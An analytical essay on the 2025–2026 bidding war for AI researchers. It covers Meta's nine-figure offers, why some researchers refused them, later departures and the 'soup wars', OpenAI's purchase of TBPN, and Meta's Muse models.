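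The rival explanation is that Meta made the offers because it was losing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Meta Offering $100 Million Salaries to Top OpenAI Researchers* presented them as desperation after the failures of Llama 4. Advisor Perspectives' *Zuckerberg's $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off* (2025) was more favorable and described Zuckerberg as "coming from behind with a viable shot". This explanation better fits the differences between companies. If belief in AI had determined the size of the offers, the biggest should have come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders made much grander predictions than Zuckerberg did. Instead, they came from Meta, which had plenty of money and weak models.

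Falling behind explains why Meta had to pay more than its rivals, but not why catching up was worth so much. In *A.I. researchers are negotiating $250M pay packages*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter called cm2187 pointed out that the second- and third-placed companies were only months behind the leader and asked whether that lead mattered. It would matter little in most software markets, but it could matter enormously if AI began to improve itself, because the leader might then pull away. The offers may reflect a belief that this could happen, but they are weak evidence of it, because a worried advertising company had reason enough to make them without it.

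### What the refusals showed

Will Depue of OpenAI wrote that "the bigger story" was that researchers were turning the money down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, wrote that opponents sometimes claimed nobody truly believed in such dangers, because nobody acted on the belief. Citing the refusals, he replied, "Some people here seem to believe something." Zvi, who is broadly on Yudkowsky's side, suggested that the researchers might simply believe that they would hate working for Zuckerberg and didn't need his money.

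The reasons researchers gave support both men, because some concerned mission and others were ordinary dislike of an employer. The Journal reported that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten. Those who stayed believed that OpenAI was closest to building AI that matched human abilities, preferred a smaller company, and did not want their work to serve a product built around advertising. Sources told Kylie Robison of Wired that they doubted Alexandr Wang's experience and were not excited by making AI "slop" for Facebook.

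People who stayed at their labs could also make a lot of money. Axios pointed out that OpenAI had itself used very large pay packages to build its lab. *13 July 2025* (Evans, 2025), citing The Information, says OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock and another $1.5 billion on cash pay in 2025. OpenAI's valuation had reached $300 billion by August, and Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at $170 billion, up from $61.5 billion in March. An employee with $20 million of Anthropic shares in March would have held about $55 million at the new price, ignoring any newly issued shares. Such shares are harder to sell than Meta's, but someone who expected the company to keep growing could refuse Zuckerberg for purely financial reasons.

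The two researchers best known for refusing Meta's offers both later joined the company. Deitke turned down $125 million and then accepted twice as much, though Zuckerberg's personal attention may also have influenced him. Gulf News presented Tulloch's refusal as a sign that top researchers were choosing independence, but he joined Meta later in 2025, for what a Thinking Machines spokesperson called personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Almost a decade earlier, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had nearly hired Tulloch away from Facebook, and Brockman later said Tulloch stayed because of the pay.

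On the *Big Technology* podcast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the strongest case that mission mattered. He said Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, "and it's not for lack of trying". He said some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He thought Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely commitment to a mission.

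Amodei also refused to match the offers, but his reason was fairness. Anthropic assigns every recruit a non-negotiable level. If Zuckerberg throws a dart at a board and hits your name, Amodei said, "that doesn't mean that you should be paid 10 times more" than an equally skilled colleague. This directly challenges the superstar argument, because it assumes that the person Meta picked is no better than the colleagues it didn't pick. Mark Chen had also appealed to fairness in his June memo, while promising to revise OpenAI's pay. Amodei's policy was convenient, since matching would have been expensive, but it risked losing people Anthropic badly needed.

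Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*, reported that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years. The lower figures for OpenAI (67 percent) and Meta (64 percent) fit Amodei's argument, but Google DeepMind, part of a huge advertising company, had kept 78 percent. The figures also mostly cover the period before Meta's offers, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to $100 million.

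Amodei himself seems to have become less sure. In August 2026 a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). By then Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other AI company. "Local man discovers economy" was one of the replies collected in The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*.

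### Why pay people whom AI may replace?

Coogan joked that true believers wouldn't care about $100 million "in a post scarcity world." If superintelligence makes everything abundant, or kills everyone, researchers have little reason to want a fortune. The offers are also puzzling on the companies' side, because if AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, a company might do better to wait for the software.

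But a company that waits may lose to one that does not. Someone has to build the AI that does the research, and only a few people had ever worked on the largest models. Training new researchers takes years, so the existing ones are most valuable just before AI replaces them. For example, Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, reportedly to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

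The same deadline gives researchers a reason to ask for more. Someone who earns $2 million a year for 20 years would make $40 million in total. If they expect the job to disappear in four years, they need $10 million a year to earn the same amount. Axios found that some researchers saw "a narrowing window" in which their skills would command a premium. Employers would not normally raise pay because a worker wants the money sooner, but in 2025 they were bidding against each other.

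Tulloch's offer is harder to explain this way, because it ran for at least six years. A company that expected AI to replace its researchers within two or three years would have little reason to reward one for staying that long. Zuckerberg may not have expected that. In his July essay he distinguished Meta's plans from those of companies that wanted to automate "all valuable work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that Meta could not control whether this happened. He argued that if everyone had a personal superintelligence, business owners would use theirs to automate other people's jobs.

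Epoch AI doubted that the window was closing. As research turns into managing many AI agents, experienced people with good judgement may become more productive, and $100 million a year "might not be enough" to hire them. That could remain true for as long as human judgement adds to what the agents can do alone, and after that pay could fall quickly.

The money might be worth most if AI takes over well-paid work without making everything free, which is the future that researchers find most worrying. People would then live on what they already own, and a few years of Meta stock could replace a lifetime of wages. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a great deal of stock often asked her what would happen if their high earnings stopped.

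## August 2025 to December 2026: departures, new models and later jokes

In mid-August 2025, about two weeks after the press reported Matt Deitke's $250 million package, Meta paused most hiring for its AI division. It also stopped staff from moving between teams, and only Alexandr Wang could approve outside hires, according to a Wall Street Journal story that To Vima republished. By then, Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers for its superintelligence effort. More than 20 came from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, but only two from Anthropic. That fits Dario Amodei's boast that Meta had done badly there, although Anthropic was also much smaller.

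### The pause, the first exits and 600 job cuts

The Telegraph put the pause down to "bubble fears" in its headline. On Hacker News, somebody asked how a company goes "from 250mil contracts to freezes in under a month", and another user answered, "By signing too many 250mil contracts." (frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News threads, has the exchange.)

The joke works better than the theory behind it, that Meta paused hiring because it expected a crash. The Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reports that Meta's memo to managers exempted "business critical roles" and said the pause would help leaders plan "our 2026 headcount growth". A company that expected a crash would be unlikely to plan for growth. The pause also need not mean a change of strategy, according to The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence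 Labs*. Investors still had a reason to worry, because paying people in new shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Morgan Stanley's analysts warned on 18 August that this might happen "without any clear innovation gains".

At least eight employees, most of them veterans, quit the new division in its first two months, according to TipRanks' summary of a Business Insider story. At least three members of the team behind Llama announced their exits around 15 August, the day a batch of Meta shares vested.

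The exits of new recruits were more embarrassing. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each went back to OpenAI after less than a month. A Meta spokesperson replied that only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab, the small team that builds the company's large language models. The Decoder called this hair-splitting, but the distinction matters somewhat because many of the best-paid recruits worked in TBD Lab.

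Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT whom Zuckerberg had named in his June memo, also nearly left. The Financial Times reported that he had signed paperwork to return to OpenAI before Meta made him chief AI scientist. Meta replied that he had held a leading role from the start, which does not contradict the report. Altman had complained in June that he had lost track of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to make its chief scientist.

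Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in October, a few months after refusing its reported offer of up to $1.5 billion. Nobody has disclosed what he accepted, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division he had just joined. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that the cuts affected the division's product and infrastructure teams and its long-standing research unit, FAIR. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that they did not affect TBD Lab, which was still hiring, according to Fortune (2025). Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing".

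This applied the superstar argument to a whole division. Meta kept the expensive people and employed fewer others around them. In June, Andrew Bosworth had assured engineers that they "didn't screw up" by joining on ordinary terms. Four months later, most of those who lost their jobs were presumably on such terms.

### The soup wars

On 1 December 2025, Mark Chen of OpenAI appeared on *Core Memory*, a podcast hosted by the technology writer Ashlee Vance. He said Zuckerberg had "hand-delivered soup to people that he was trying to recruit from us", and added, "I think he hand-cooked the soup." According to the transcript, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen also admitted that he had since taken soup to people he wanted to hire from Meta. He said he preferred to buy it because "it's better if you get like Michelin star soup".

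The story revived the joke by replacing the huge sum with homemade soup. One of the world's richest men on a doorstep with a pot of soup is easier to picture than $100 million. The soup also made the money seem less persuasive, since someone who can offer a fortune shouldn't need to cook. It was the only part of Meta's offer that OpenAI could easily match. Chen said that OpenAI did not "counter dollar for dollar", and that people stayed for a fraction of what Meta would have paid them.

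Chen told the story to correct the impression that researchers moved only from OpenAI to Meta. He said that Meta had approached half of his direct reports, without success, before it hired anyone from OpenAI. Asked why soup had caught on, he mentioned that there had been flowers as well and said, "I play into the meme."

The press made Chen's account sound more certain than he had, much as it had done with Altman's. Chen had guessed that Meta might have "something like $10 billion" a year to spend on talent. *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025) turned this guess into a "$10 billion war chest" and dropped Chen's "I think" from the claim about cooking. It also listed "$100 million signing bonuses" among the tactics the companies had already used, five months after Meta and Lucas Beyer had denied them.

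The soup was still a running joke in mid-2026. The show notes for Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), an interview with Wang that May, list it alongside the "incredible pay packages". In June 2026 Chen cooked Korean tofu soup on camera for Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), an episode inspired by the story. He called the story "absolutely a true story" and said, "I think we came out on top." This time he said he had taken soup to OpenAI's own researchers, whereas in December he had mentioned recruits from Meta. He may have done both. He also joked that he would open a noodle stand once the race to build human-level AI was over.

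### OpenAI hires Pang and buys TBPN

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Ruoming Pang, the former Apple researcher with the $200 million package. He had stayed at Meta about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. OpenAI had pursued him for several of those months. Before he left, he reportedly told colleagues he was happy at Meta, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*.

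The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn covered the move as *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026). The English headline overstated the sum tenfold, since $200 million is about 1.4 billion yuan. More importantly, Meta had not handed over the whole sum. If the package was $200 million in shares that vested in equal quarterly parts over four years, Pang would have received two of the 16 parts after seven months, worth $25 million, and given up the other $175 million. He might have received less, because Meta had tied the money to targets.

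On 2 April OpenAI bought TBPN, the show that had made the "TRADED" card about Jiahui Yu's departure from OpenAI. "It is 364 days until April Fool's," Jordi Hays told viewers as John Coogan introduced the news.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and "make their own editorial decisions". OpenAI also said it looked forward to using the hosts' talent for communications and marketing outside the show, and it placed them under Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. It is hard to see how people can help with a company's publicity and also cover it independently, even if nobody ever interferes with an episode.

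A second concern was that TBPN would become financially dependent on OpenAI. The show had expected about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, but its advertising business would now wind down, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. Axios also doubted that OpenAI's competitors would still agree to interviews on the show, where Zuckerberg had been a guest.

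Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, saw the purchase as an attempt "to control the conversation within the industry". She said in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that the plan could backfire if viewers came to see the show as publicity and took it less seriously. The audience was small, with about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, but it included many founders, investors and executives.

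Coogan answered that "we can say whatever we want because we're live". Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". He and Coogan had known each other for about 13 years, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent. The show had made fun of OpenAI in June 2025 despite their friendship, but Altman was not paying the hosts then.

### The Muse models

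The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. It could reason through problems and work with images as well as text. Meta had no reasoning model when Altman made his claim.

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, gave Muse Spark 52 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, 智东西 reported. The new score put Muse Spark between two Anthropic models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta followed with an image generator and a video generator in July.

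On 8 September Meta launched an agent, also called Muse, which can send emails, shop online and carry out other tasks with the user's permission. Meta released a new family of open-source models alongside it, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

In his June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg had set the goal of reaching the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta had come close within ten months, judging by Muse Spark's score. It was also competing on price, and by September it had released a very cheap coding agent, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

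### Arrivals and exits in 2026

Meta kept hiring throughout. Five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab joined in the spring, according to TNW. In June Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that protects companies' AI systems from attack. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta wanted them to make its agents safer.

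In August Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, moved to Meta (MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026)). He had just left OpenAI, as had fellow co-founder Barret Zoph, who went to Google. In June 2025 Hays had called the movement of researchers "very one way", but a year later researchers were moving in every direction. "TRADED" now described the moves better, though the companies still were not exchanging researchers.

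Song soon showed that she did not share all of her new employer's views. That summer she and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to prepare a way of slowing AI development. In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that argued for "delivering superintelligence to everyone" and criticised other AI developers for their talk of doom. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, contrasted the essay with the statement in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Newton thought Zuckerberg treated safety as a question of who has the technology and neglected whether anyone can control it.

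Yu announced on 14 August that he was leaving to start a company. He said that something vital to humanity's future was getting little attention, but did not say what. He had been at Meta for 14 months and had led its work on models that handle images, sound and video.

Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September that he was leaving. According to Albergotti, he had waited for Meta to launch the Muse agent, which it did the day before. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story.

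The table compares the sums attached to the three best-known departures with what news reports established about their pay.

| Recruit | Time at Meta | Next employer | Sum in the coverage | What is known about the pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoming Pang | About 7 months | OpenAI | $200 million | Reported package over several years, tied to targets |
| Jiahui Yu | 14 months | His own start-up | $100 million | No reported figure |
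| Andrew Tulloch | 11 months | Anthropic, reportedly | $1.5 billion | Refused the reported offer and joined on undisclosed terms |

智东西 shows how Yu came to be linked to $100 million. It repeated Altman's claim about $100 million bonuses, then Meta's reply that only a few leaders could get that much in total. It reasoned that Yu was "very likely" one of them because he was a key figure at the lab. The headline dropped "very likely" and said Zuckerberg had lured him with 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. Yu may well have earned that much, but his importance to the lab isn't evidence that he did.

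Tulloch's case is odder because he had publicly turned the money down. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reported that Meta had hired him with a package worth up to $1.5 billion, but also said that he had refused it. 凤凰网科技 reported that he had refused the offer and joined months later for undisclosed pay. The claim that he accepted the package is less accurate, but it makes a better story because he left after 11 months.

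### Two verdicts on the spending

People who think the hiring worked can point to Meta's models, which had fallen badly behind in the spring of 2025 and were competitive again a year later. Yu and Tulloch left after their teams had released something, so Meta got finished work from them. It also stopped paying them when they left, so a short stay cost much less than the headline figures.

智东西 took the opposite view and concluded that Zuckerberg was failing to keep people at Meta by paying them enormous sums. TNW likewise asked how long money alone could hold a lab together. Roon had objected in 2025 that researchers take their old employer's knowledge with them. Meta had gained from this when it hired from OpenAI, but now Pang could take what he had learned at Meta to OpenAI.

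The evidence for the first verdict is somewhat stronger. Meta needed working models more than any particular person to stay for four years, and the famous exits account for only a handful of the more than 50 early recruits. But the models are not evidence that the largest packages were necessary. Meta also spent tens of billions of dollars on computing, and a team paid a tenth as much might have done nearly as well with the same chips.
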